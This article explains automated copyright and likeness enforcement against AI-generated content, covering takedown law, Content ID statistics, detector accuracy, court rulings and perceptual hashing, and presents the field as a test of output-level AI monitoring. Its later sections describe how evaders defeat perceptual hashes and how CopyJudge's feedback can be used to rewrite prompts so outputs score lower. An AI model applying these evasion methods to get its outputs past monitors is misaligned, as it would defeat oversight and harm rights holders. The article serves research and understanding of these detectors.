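# Automated copyright and likeness enforcement against AI-generated content: detection, evasion, and what they show about monitoring AI outputs

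## What automated rights enforcement is and how its accuracy is measured

Automated rights enforcement is the use of software to find material that copies a protected work or imitates a real person, and then to block it, remove it or redirect the money it earns. It was first developed to deal with pirated music and film on websites that host their users' uploads. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made enforcement harder. A generated song can imitate a singer's voice without containing any of her recordings, and a generated picture can closely resemble a photograph without containing any part of the original file. Enforcement software mostly checks the finished item rather than how it was made. This makes the field a test case for output-level monitoring of AI, which looks for harm in what a model produces without examining the model, its training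 or its users.

Automated rights enforcement involves four parties. The rights holder owns a copyright or is the person whose face or voice somebody imitates. The uploader puts an item online. The platform hosts it, as YouTube does, or links to it, as Google Search does. The AI company trains a model and runs the service that may have produced the item. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, owns YouTube, runs Google Search and sells generative models.

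Detection happens in four places, with different information available in each. Platforms scan uploads, and they have the file but usually not the model or instructions that produced it. Rights holders and their contractors search the open web for copies, where they see only what is public. AI companies can run an output filter, which checks a result before the user sees it. They have both the user's request and the result, but they cannot see what happens to the file after the user saves it. In court, experts for the two sides compare works or test a model for traces of its training data, sometimes using internal records that a judge has ordered a company to hand over.

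Web search receives the most takedown requests. Google Search handled 250,000 takedown notices a year fifteen years ago and more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to *A DMCA "Bot War"*, an article on the copyright and piracy news site TorrentFreak. *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, by Van der Sar, puts the running total at 21.3 billion web addresses by late November 2026. Link-Busters, a contractor for book publishers, alone reported almost exactly ten million addresses a day for most of the second half of September. These totals are a poor measure of how much infringement has been found, because 54% of the addresses that rights holders reported in November were not in Google's index. Reporting those addresses removed nothing that a searcher could have clicked on, although it was still useful because Google blocks such pages in advance.

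### Notice and takedown

The notices are based on section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Under its "safe harbour", an online service that meets certain conditions owes no money for its users' copyright infringements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure. The rights holder sends a notice that identifies the work, gives the location of the copy and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The service must then remove the material "expeditiously" and tell the uploader, who can send a counter-notice if the removal was a mistake. The service must restore the material ten to fourteen business days after receiving a counter-notice, unless the sender of the original notice has sued, which is the first point at which a judge would look at the dispute.

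The process requires more of an uploader who disputes a removal than of the sender of a notice. The sender swears, under penalty of perjury, only to being authorised to act for the copyright owner. The uploader must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The service also has a reason to favour removal, since it can lose the safe harbour if it ignores a valid notice. Under the statute's text, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, a service that takes material down in good faith is not liable for the removal even if the material turns out to be lawful, provided that it follows the steps for notifying the uploader and restoring the material.

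Section 512 does not require a service to search for copies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. American platforms that scan every upload do so by choice or under private agreements. Section 512's procedure also covers only copyright, so someone who appears in a photograph but did not take it usually cannot use the procedure. Complaints about imitated faces and voices go through other laws and the platforms' own rules, although YouTube now lists them beside copyright matches in one menu, according to Rijo's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026).

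### Article 17

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform that gives the public access to copyrighted works uploaded by its users is itself using those works and needs a licence. Without one, it is liable unless it can show that it (1) made best efforts to get a licence, (2) made best efforts, by high industry standards, to keep off its service the specific works for which rights holders had supplied the necessary information, and (3) removed material promptly on notice and tried to stop the same work from being uploaded again. Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

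The same article protects uploaders. Cooperation between platforms and rights holders must not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. Platforms must offer a complaints procedure, and a human must review decisions to remove or block. The article also must not lead to any "general monitoring obligation", though a large platform probably cannot keep a particular song off its pages without comparing every upload with it. A similarity score alone cannot separate parody from infringement, because a parody resembles its target by design. The directive does not define "best efforts". The European Audiovisual Observatory, summarising the European Commission's guidance, describes it as an autonomous notion of EU law, which national legislators must interpret in light of the directive's aims.

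Section 512's hosting provision and Article 17 both address material that users upload, and neither mentions files that a generative service makes itself.

### Content ID

The best-documented scanning system is YouTube's Content ID. A rights holder supplies a reference, which YouTube's *What is a reference?* defines as a copy of a video or audio recording that serves as the source file for matching. YouTube uses the reference to compute a fingerprint, a compact description of how the recording looks or sounds. (A closely related tool is the perceptual hash, a short code that comes out similar for items that look or sound alike.) Content ID then compares the fingerprint with other users' uploads, and a match produces a claim. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the rights holder's settings determine whether the video is blocked, carries advertisements whose revenue goes to the rights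 holder, or stays up while the rights holder tracks its viewing figures. The outcome can differ by country. A claim is a private measure, separate from a legal removal request, and YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims* says it usually doesn't affect the uploader's account.

Only rights holders with exclusive rights to a substantial body of frequently uploaded material may use Content ID. Others can fill in a web form or, if they qualify, use a simpler tool that looks for copies of their own videos. Content ID can find only works for which it has a reference, and no complete set of references exists. Even the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, as Mullin (2026) points out on Techdirt in arguing against a California bill that would make AI developers disclose the registered works they train on. A match also doesn't prove who owns the work. *How an AI Content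 Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports a case in which a company founded the year before claimed a musician's own five-year-old recording.

The newest official figures, for 2025, appear in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than in 2024. Only 4,454 rights holders actively used it, but they accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. In over 90% of claims, they left the video up and took the advertising money. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. In 10,698 cases, the dispute continued until the rights holder had to sue or drop the claim. Fewer than 1% of these cases led to a lawsuit, or about a hundred at most.

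The 0.51% is not an error rate, because uploaders don't dispute every mistaken claim. An uploader who earns nothing from a video loses little when someone else's advertisements run on it, and may never object. A successful dispute also doesn't prove that the claim was mistaken, because YouTube counts a dispute as won when the claimant fails to respond in time. About 8.7 million claims, or roughly 0.35% of the total, failed when uploaders disputed them. These figures don't cover the copies that Content ID missed.

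### Three questions that need different tests

Content ID addresses one question, whether an upload matches a registered work. Arguments about AI and copyright often run it together with two others.

| Question | Technique |
|---|---|
| Does this output copy work X? | Compare it with a reference, using fingerprints, perceptual hashes or descriptors (lists of numbers from a neural network that places similar images close together) |
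| Was it made by AI? | Look for a watermark (a hidden signal that the generator put there), or run a classifier trained on examples of human and machine work |
| Was X used in training? | Test the model itself: membership inference (judging from its behaviour whether it trained on X), extraction (getting it to output X nearly intact), or a search for canaries (unique random items planted in published data) |

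The answers are independent of one another. A person can copy X by hand without any AI, and an AI-generated picture may copy nothing that anyone owns. A model can train on a novel and never reproduce a sentence of it, and a user can upload a photograph to a model that was not trained on it and ask for a close imitation. So even a perfect watermark detector cannot establish infringement, and a clean result from a copy detector doesn't show whether the model trained on the work. Anyone with the two files can compare them, but a training test requires at least the ability to query the model.

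### Thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system declares a match. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, writes in its *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) that the right threshold depends on context, since a platform may prefer to miss more copies to flag fewer innocent images, or the reverse. The same tradeoff applies to YouTube's Content ID, which has to find altered copies but, in YouTube's words, "cannot extrapolate so far" that it flags works that are merely similar.

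Researchers often summarize the trade-off in one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random real case above a random innocent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how well one will work in practice because it doesn't measure the share of flags that are correct. That share depends heavily on how rare real cases are.

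Suppose that 100,000 of 100 million uploads (0.1%) infringe, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95,000 infringing uploads and 99,900 innocent ones, so about half of its flags are wrong despite its low error rates. If 1% of uploads infringed instead, about nine in ten flags would be right. At the original infringement rate, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would achieve the same. Catching every infringing upload would barely help, because it would add only 5,000 right flags and leave all 99,900 wrong ones.

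A detector can have a high AUC and still have this problem. One that ranks every infringing upload above 98% of the innocent ones and below the remaining 2% has an AUC of 0.98. But any threshold low enough to catch even one infringing upload also flags that 2%, which in this example is 1,998,000 innocent uploads.

Measuring either error rate requires test items whose true status is already known, which a platform's own statistics do not provide. *Out of Tune?*, by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand private videos to YouTube. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos that it should have left alone and missed 45% of those that it should have flagged. Those rates are only slightly better than chance, but the paper describes the matching technology as advanced and attributes the wrongful flags to "copyright trolls", people who claim works they have no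 right to. The false positives are legal errors, and many may be correct matches to a reference that should never have been in the database. The 45% false positive rate is also a share of innocent test videos, while the 0.35% above is a share of claims, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Interpreting any accuracy figure in this field requires knowing what it is a share of and what counts as an error.

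### Kinds of evader

Error rates also depend on who is trying to evade the detector. Evasion means changing an item so that the detector misses it but people still recognise it. Researchers classify evaders by what they know. A white-box evader has full knowledge of the detector and can calculate which small change will lower the detector's score the most. A black-box evader doesn't know how the detector works internally and may learn only whether an upload went through. An adaptive evader tailors the change to the particular detector and may have either level of knowledge.

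Most of the alterations YouTube illustrates are generic, such as mirrored pictures, added frames and shifted colours. A detector can do very well against these changes, which its builders can anticipate and test, and still fail against someone who has studied it. A true-positive rate from tests on cropped and compressed copies is therefore no evidence of how well the detector works against an evader who adapts to it. Ofcom warns that people can also alter harmless images so that a system flags them.

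Measuring how often evasion succeeds on a live platform is much harder, because copies that evade detection don't appear in the list of matches. YouTube acknowledges that Content ID misses some copies because uploaders deliberately evade it, and others because the copied passage is too short. The closest available count is the number of claims rights holders made manually on videos Content ID had missed, which includes only copies that somebody noticed. There were 3.7 million of these claims in the second half of 2023, compared with about a billion automatic ones.

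## Copy, derivative work and style: what the law protects and what software can measure

Researchers need a definition of copying before they can count a detector's mistakes, but courts and engineers define it differently. Engineers start from files and distinguish exact copies, which reproduce a whole work unchanged, from near-duplicates, which have small changes such as cropping, compression or recolouring. Courts ask whether someone took protected expression from another person's work. Someone can do that by taking a few hundred words, or by making a picture that matches no existing picture.

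### What copyright protects

In US law, a copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce, adapt, distribute, display and perform the work. To prove copying, a rights holder must show access and substantial similarity, according to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025). Access means that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. This is required because copyright does not forbid independent creation. If two photographers happen to take the same picture of a bridge, neither infringes the other's copyright. Substantial similarity is harder to define, and the paper says that precise definitions of such concepts are "perhaps impossible". Courts in different parts of the country use different tests, many of which depend on whether an ordinary observer would think that the later work took protected material from the earlier one.

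Only similarity of expression counts, because copyright does not protect ideas. Lovers from feuding families are an idea, while the dialogue and scenes of a particular play about them are expression. In a 1930 case about a play and a film that both used this idea, Judge Learned Hand observed that one can describe a play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its events. At some point the description becomes too general to protect, and Hand thought nobody would ever be able to fix that point.

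A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, a film of a novel or an arrangement of a song. Making one without permission infringes US copyright even if the new author adds a great deal.

Style is a manner shared by many works, such as an artist's brushwork or way of drawing faces. Copyright protects particular works, so anyone may imitate a style, but a shared style can still count when a court decides whether one work infringes another. In 1987, a New York court ruled that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of Manhattan and the world beyond it, and treated the shared style as part of the expression that the poster had copied.

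European law reaches similar results through different rules. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in whole or in part", and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that even an eleven-word extract can count as partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The EU has no general rule on adaptations, so national laws differ. In Germany, publishing an adaptation requires the original author's consent unless the new work keeps a sufficient distance from the old one. Germany also protects photographs that show no originality, but for a shorter time. British law forbids copying any "substantial part" of a work, and judges assess what is substantial by quality more than quantity. Its adaptation right covers texts and music but not pictures, so a picture's copyright owner has to argue that an altered version is a copy. None of these systems protects style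 as such.

### Five cases

A recoloured photograph is the easiest case for both courts and software. A court would ask whether the photograph is original, which requires little creativity, and whether its framing and lighting survive the change of colour. The harder question would be whether a defence applies, such as fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation on fair use in a case about an orange silkscreen Warhol made from a photograph of the musician Prince. A copy detector should give the recoloured photograph a high score because its designers trained it to ignore colour, but a plain comparison of pixel values may show a large difference between the two versions.

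A picture of a known character in a new pose may have no original to match. US courts protect a sufficiently distinctive character separately from any one drawing or film frame, so a court would ask whether the new picture shows the traits that make the character distinctive. A detector that looks for copies of a particular picture may give the new one a low score even though a model that recognises what a picture shows will score it highly.

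For a picture in a living artist's style, a court would ask which particular work the picture took expression from. If there is none, the claim fails. Software that measures style would still give the picture a high score, and a descriptor that responds to subject and palette might too. That score could accurately measure resemblance without having any bearing on infringement.

A song with new lyrics over an old melody involves two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. If a new band plays the melody, it copies the composition but not the recording. A court would ask whether the melody was original to its composer and how much of it the new song uses, and the new lyrics would not be a defence. A fingerprint of the old recording may not match the new one, because they share no recorded sound. Software that extracts the melody could find the match, but it would also match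 two songs that borrowed from the same folk melody.

Whether a close paraphrase of a chapter infringes copyright depends on the kind of book. If the chapter comes from a novel, a court would compare the sequence of scenes, the characters and the dialogue, and it could find infringement even if no sentence matched. If it comes from a history, anyone may retell the facts. In 2007, the English Court of Appeal rejected a claim that *The Da Vinci Code* infringed an earlier book by using its central historical theory. Similarity software would give both paraphrases a low score for shared words and a high score for shared meaning.

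*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) presents PSALM, a system meant to score written works on criteria closer to the legal ones. It uses a language model to make ten separate assessments under EU law, including character similarity and pastiche. Almost all the average scores fell within 0.1 of the intended value, but the researchers had written the test pairs themselves as clear examples of each degree of similarity. PSALM was better at identifying very high or very low similarity than at settling borderline cases, and the researchers caution that the test doesn't show agreement with lawyers or courts.

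### CopyJudge

*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable system for pictures. It scores how similar a generated image is to a known protected image, and declares infringement if the score exceeds a threshold. *AMCR* (2025), another system for judging generated pictures, uses the same rule. CopyJudge computes its score by imitating the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, which US courts developed for software disputes. Each stage is carried out by a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. CopyJudge's experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

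1. **Abstraction:** one model describes both pictures in words, covering elements such as composition, theme, colours and texture.
2. **Filtration:** a second model removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as generic concepts, common patterns and public-domain material. For a picture of Mickey Mouse, it keeps features such as the oval eyes and the combination of red shorts, oversized yellow shoes and round black ears.
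3. **Comparison:** three models each score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1, with a confidence level and reasons. Each then reads the others' answers and may revise its own. The debate stops when the scores nearly agree, or after five rounds.
4. **Final judgment:** another model reads the result of the debate and gives the final score.

The scoring models also receive sample pictures with human similarity ratings. Filtration is the hardest stage because it depends on facts that neither picture contains. For example, the US copyright in the earliest Mickey Mouse films expired in 2024, so filtration would require information about which of the character's features were added later.

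The first test used 4,000 pairs of real and generated images from D-Rep, a dataset in which people rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. Liu and colleagues counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement. CopyJudge agreed with that label on 75.67% of pairs. A program that always answered "no" would have been right on about 73%, because only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, judging by the scores of the weakest methods, which flagged almost everything. The paper also reports an F1 score, which combines the share of infringing pairs caught with the share of flags that are correct. Together, the agreement rate and F1 score imply that CopyJudge caught slightly under half of the infringing pairs and that about 55% of its flags were correct. PDF-Emb, a detector trained on 36,000 samples from the same dataset, did somewhat better, with 79.90% agreement.

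The second test used ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. The researchers generated pictures with three models and picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture per subject from each model. The table shows counts derived from the published accuracy and F1 scores. SSCD is a descriptor designed to recognise a picture after it has been edited.

| Method | Characters: caught, of 30 | Characters: wrongly flagged, of 30 | Artworks: caught, of 30 | Artworks: wrongly flagged, of 30 |
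|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 30 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| SSCD | 30 | 25 | 28 | 4 |
| PDF-Emb | 29 | 22 | 23 | 4 |
| CopyJudge | 25 | 0 | 26 | 0 |

CopyJudge's advantage is largest on characters, where an infringing picture need not resemble any one original. On artworks, SSCD caught two more infringing pictures but raised four false alarms. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older methods, because the researchers set every method's threshold to maximise its F1 score, and a method that separates the two groups poorly usually does that by flagging nearly everything. The researchers also chose the pictures and decided which ones infringed, so the test measures agreement with their view of fairly clear cases, and no label in either test came from a court.

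The legal procedure may contribute only a little. On 200 D-Rep pairs, a single model without the extra stages reached 73.7% accuracy, and the full system reached 78.5%. Adding only abstraction and filtration raised accuracy to 76.5%. Adding only the human-rated examples also raised it to 76.5%, and improved the F1 score more.

Liu and colleagues also used CopyJudge's feedback to rewrite prompts so that the pictures would score lower. For cartoon characters, the average score of pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion v2 fell from 0.81 to 0.45. Because CopyJudge was used both to guide the changes and to score the results, part of the drop may come from tuning the pictures to its weaknesses. Someone trying to evade detection could use the same feedback to adjust their prompts.

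### Measuring originality

Filtration would be more reliable if software could measure how generic a picture is. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on the idea that an image generator needs only a short description to reproduce something familiar. The method uses textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and searches for an artificial word, or token, that makes it draw a given picture. The researchers try one to five tokens, and for each number they generate 20 pictures and average their distance from the original. The smallest number of tokens that reproduces the picture is the measure of its originality. They also check that the generator can still vary the picture, for instance by adding a cat, to make sure that the tokens don't simply encode that exact image.

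They first tested the method on a generator trained only on coloured shapes, so that they knew how often each kind of picture appeared in its training data. Common pictures mostly needed one token, rare ones two or three, and ones absent from the training data four or five. They gave only a few examples for the public version of Stable Diffusion. With one token, its output was an average distance of 0.28 to 0.43 from common pictures and 0.6 to 0.77 from pictures that a human expert had labelled original.

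The token count measures familiarity, which is different from originality in copyright law. In the paper's own example, Van Gogh's *Starry Night* needs only one token. The painting is familiar because so many copies of it exist, not because it is generic. Under US law, a work is original if its author created it independently and with a minimum of creativity, however famous it later becomes. A filter based on token counts could therefore discard the most famous characters as common property, although their owners are among the most likely to sue.

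Haviv and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier proposal by Scheffler and colleagues, which measures how much shorter the description of a work becomes for someone who has the allegedly copied work. The earlier method avoids the problem of fame because it compares two particular works, but it can go wrong when the older work has a distinctive trait that is not original.

### What courts have decided

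The clearest rulings on generated outputs concern text that nearly repeats the original. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about nine song lyrics, brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had obtained the lyrics from ChatGPT with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court compared these outputs with the originals and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, even though it did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained them on. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex (PwC, *LG München*). The court held that the memorised lyrics in the model and the lyrics shown to users were both unlawful reproductions. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because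 users had not provoked them with elaborate prompts.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the law firm summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

The same court went further in LG München I (2026), its July judgment against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court found Suno had infringed GEMA's rights in six compositions through training, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public and the model's outputs. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. Because the case was about compositions, it is the closest of these rulings to the example of the old melody.

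In November 2025, the High Court in London rejected a different argument, that Stability AI's model Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" brought into the UK. The photo agency Getty Images, which brought the case, had dropped its claims about training and outputs after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal* describes a key question on appeal as whether a model has to store an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal will not settle how similar a generated picture may be to a photograph, because Getty withdrew that claim.

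The film studios' cases against the image generator Midjourney could address the example of the character in a new pose. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), Disney and Universal sued in 2025 over pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. Midjourney argues that training on such pictures is fair use. A federal court in California has combined the cases, and the parties are still exchanging evidence. On 29 September 2026, a judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must hand over all the image and video data used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). In mid-October, the court had not yet ruled on Midjourney's request to dismiss the claim that it contributed to infringement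 by its users. That request relies on a Supreme Court decision of March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

The EU's Court of Justice may also rule on AI outputs. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court.

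### Is a similarity score enough?

A distance between two works probably cannot define infringement. It is the same in both directions, but an earlier work cannot infringe a later one. It also doesn't show whether the second author had access to the first work or a licence to use it, or whether the first work's copyright has expired. Software may also score a lawful picture in an artist's style as closer to her paintings than an unlawful picture of a known character is to any film frame. In that case, any threshold that flags the unlawful picture will also flag the lawful one.

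In *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, Man, Wei and Chen (2025) measure how much a model's outputs depend on a work rather than how closely they resemble it. They define a model as infringing a work if including the work in the training data makes some outputs much more likely. Retraining a large model without each work would be impractical, so they train copies of the model further, to learn or forget the work, and measure how much the outputs change. The method's average AUC was above 0.8 for each of four models. This addresses the problem of access but doesn't separate idea from expression, because a model can depend heavily on a painting for its style without reproducing anything protected. Haviv and colleagues cite a similar objection from Elkin-Koren and colleagues, who argue that requiring a model not to depend on individual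 works can be stricter than copyright law is meant to be.

A detector can be useful without defining infringement if it ranks cases so that people can review the most suspicious ones. Reviewers can then check for licences, expired copyrights and parody. PSALM's results suit this arrangement because software could sort the clear cases and leave the borderline ones to people.

But ranking works only if infringing items score high enough for someone to look at them. At the threshold in the D-Rep test, CopyJudge would have left more than half of the infringing pairs out of the review queue. A lower threshold would recover some of them but give reviewers more non-infringing pictures to check. The case for ranking also doesn't apply to systems that act on a score before anyone has looked at the work, as Content ID does when it makes automatic claims.

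## Perceptual hashes: matching near-duplicates, and how they are evaded

Recognising a near-duplicate is easier than judging substantial similarity, because a near-duplicate is made from the original file. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file by a fixed procedure. A platform can store the hashes of a million registered pictures in far less space than the pictures themselves, and can quickly compare the hash of a new upload with all the stored hashes.

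Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone who re-saves a picture at a lower quality gets past the check. Perceptual hashes change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. They compare whole pictures rather than the objects in them. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

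### A worked example

The difference hash, or dHash, shrinks a picture to a greyscale grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then compares each pixel with its right-hand neighbour. Each comparison produces one bit, which is 1 if the left pixel is brighter and 0 otherwise. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows make 64 bits. A grid four pixels wide and three high would produce nine bits. Brightness here runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

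| Row | Brightness | Comparisons | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 180, 190, 90 | 200 > 180, 180 < 190, 190 > 90 | 101 |
| 2 | 60, 75, 110, 105 | 60 < 75, 75 < 110, 110 > 105 | 001 |
| 3 | 40, 35, 30, 85 | 40 > 35, 35 > 30, 30 < 85 | 110 |

The hash is 101001110. Brightening every pixel by 20 changes none of the comparisons, so the hash stays the same. If compression instead changes the two middle values of row 1 from 180 and 190 to 186 and 184, one comparison reverses and the hash becomes 111001110. The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of positions in which they differ, here 1 out of 9. Mirroring the picture from left to right changes the hash far more, to 010011100, which differs from the original in 5 of 9 positions, about as many as an unrelated picture's would.

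The bit that flipped depended on a gap of only 10 brightness levels. Flipping the last bit of row 1 would require closing a gap of 100. Every perceptual hash has some bits that are close to flipping, and the picture determines which ones.

Nearly all matching systems declare a match if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ, where r is the reference, q is the query, f computes the hash, s measures similarity and τ is the threshold. For hashes made of bits, s can be the share of bits that agree. With τ at 0.8, the compressed copy above matches (8 of 9 bits agree) and the mirrored one does not (4 of 9).

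### Cosine transforms and neural networks

A better-known hash, pHash, uses a discrete cosine transform instead of comparing neighbours. The transform rewrites a grid of brightness values as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that describe slow changes across the picture to fine ones that describe detail. pHash shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels, applies the transform, keeps 64 of the broadest patterns and sets one bit for each according to whether its weight is above the median. Compression and blurring mostly remove fine detail, so they change few bits. Mirroring reverses the sign of every other wave's weight, which flips about half the bits. McKeown (2025) showed in *Beyond Hamming Distance* that comparing the codes differently can remove this weakness without changing the hash.

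Meta's PDQ, released as open-source software in 2019, applies the same method to a 64-by-64 grid and produces a 256-bit hash. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to find known images of child abuse, divides a picture into blocks and measures the strength of the edges in each. Microsoft never published the details, but *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes a function whose outputs are identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images.

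Learned hashes use a neural network to select the features that matter. Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 for checking photographs on users' own devices. Its network turns a picture into 128 numbers, which define a point in 128-dimensional space. Each of the hash's 96 bits records which side of a different fixed plane that point is on. Apple trained the network to put altered versions of one picture close together and different pictures far apart. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (Singhi, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes DINOHash, which is built on DINOv2, an existing network whose 768 output numbers change little when somebody crops or recolours a picture. DINOHash reduces these to 96 uncorrelated numbers and keeps only their signs. Its developers also trained it on pictures they had altered to mislead it, a technique called adversarial training.

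Learned features cope better than pHash with some edits and worse with others. De Geest, De Smet and colleagues, in *Perceptual Hashing Using Pretrained Vision Transformers*, compared pHash with the features of a large pretrained network. On blurring, compression, faded colours and halved size, pHash had an AUC of 0.999 and the network between 0.946 and 0.982. After a 90-degree rotation, pHash fell to 0.000 and the network to 0.678. An AUC of 0.000 probably means that only a match with the correct original counted. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA is also resilient to compression but has limited robustness to cropping.

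A platform can catch rotated and mirrored copies by storing a hash for each orientation of a reference. But storing all eight combinations of quarter-turns and mirroring gives an innocent upload about eight times as many chances to match a stored hash by accident.

### Chance matches

A collision is a match between two unrelated items. If all 64 bits of a hash were independent and each were equally likely to be 0 or 1, comparing two unrelated pictures would be like tossing 64 coins. The chance that at most 10 bits differ would be

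Σ C(64, i) / 2⁶⁴, for i from 0 to 10, ≈ 0.00000001,

where C(64, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits differ. That is about 1 in 100 million for each pair. But a platform compares each upload with every reference. Against a million references, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one is about 1%. Longer hashes help. With 96 independent bits and at most 19 differing, the chance is about 1 in a billion per pair.

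Real pictures produce far more false matches than they would if their hash bits were independent. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, measured how often ordinary pictures matched a database of 100,000 unrelated ones, after removing duplicates. They applied these rates to the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017. With pHash and a limit of 10 differing bits, they estimated 104 million false matches a day, or 2.3% of images, compared with 0.1% if the bits were independent. With a stricter limit of 6 bits, they estimated about 2 million a day, or 0.04% of images, which is still roughly a thousand times the rate for independent bits.

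The bits are not independent because pictures resemble each other in predictable ways. Skies are bright and at the top, subjects tend to be in the middle, and plain backgrounds leave little for a hash to measure. In *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2023) made about 50 million comparisons between randomly chosen photographs. Distances for Wavehash, a 64-bit hash, varied as widely as they would with only about 16 independent bits, and 5,527 photographs had the same hash. For pHash, the spread was close to what independent bits would give, yet some pairs differed in only 6 bits, which would almost never happen with independent bits in a test of that size. Some of the closest pairs may have been near-duplicates, since McKeown and Buchanan removed only exact copies. Still, a hash that looks nearly random on average can produce far too many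 of the close matches that lead to false claims.

### Evasion studies from 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Hao and colleagues showed that they could alter a picture so that its hash was very different but it still looked much the same. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper by security researchers, this worked even against a scanner on a company's own server, which an outsider can query only a limited number of times. Changes that defeated one hash also tended to defeat others.

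Jain and colleagues then tested five hashes, including pHash, dHash and PDQ, on 10,000 pictures each. Their evader did not know how the hash worked but could obtain the hash of any picture as often as needed. The evasion succeeded every time except once. Keeping lists of altered copies would not have helped, because repeated attempts on the same picture produced widely different hashes. Loosening pHash's threshold from 6 differing bits to 14 still did not catch the altered copies, and it raised the estimated false matches to 3.3 billion a day, almost three-quarters of all images.

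For hashes that use a cosine transform, Jain and colleagues also calculated the smallest change that can evade a match. The transform preserves distances, so moving its output by a distance T requires moving the shrunken picture by at least T, and some changes of exactly that size are enough. The changes made by their black-box method were within twice this minimum 96% of the time. A hash is useful because its output moves gradually as the picture changes, but this therefore also limits how large a change an evader needs.

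Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the NeuralHash network from a Mac, which gave them full knowledge of it. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 test pictures while keeping the average structural similarity to the originals at 0.9999 (SSIM, where 1 means identical). They counted a one-bit change as success, which would defeat only a system that requires identical hashes. But when they required half the bits to change, they still succeeded every time, and the average similarity fell only to 0.96.

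They also applied ordinary edits to nearly 1.3 million pictures. On average, rotating a picture by one degree changed just over 5% of NeuralHash's bits, moderate compression changed about 2%, and mirroring changed 29%. A system that accepted differences of up to 20% would therefore miss most mirrored copies, which require no expertise to make.

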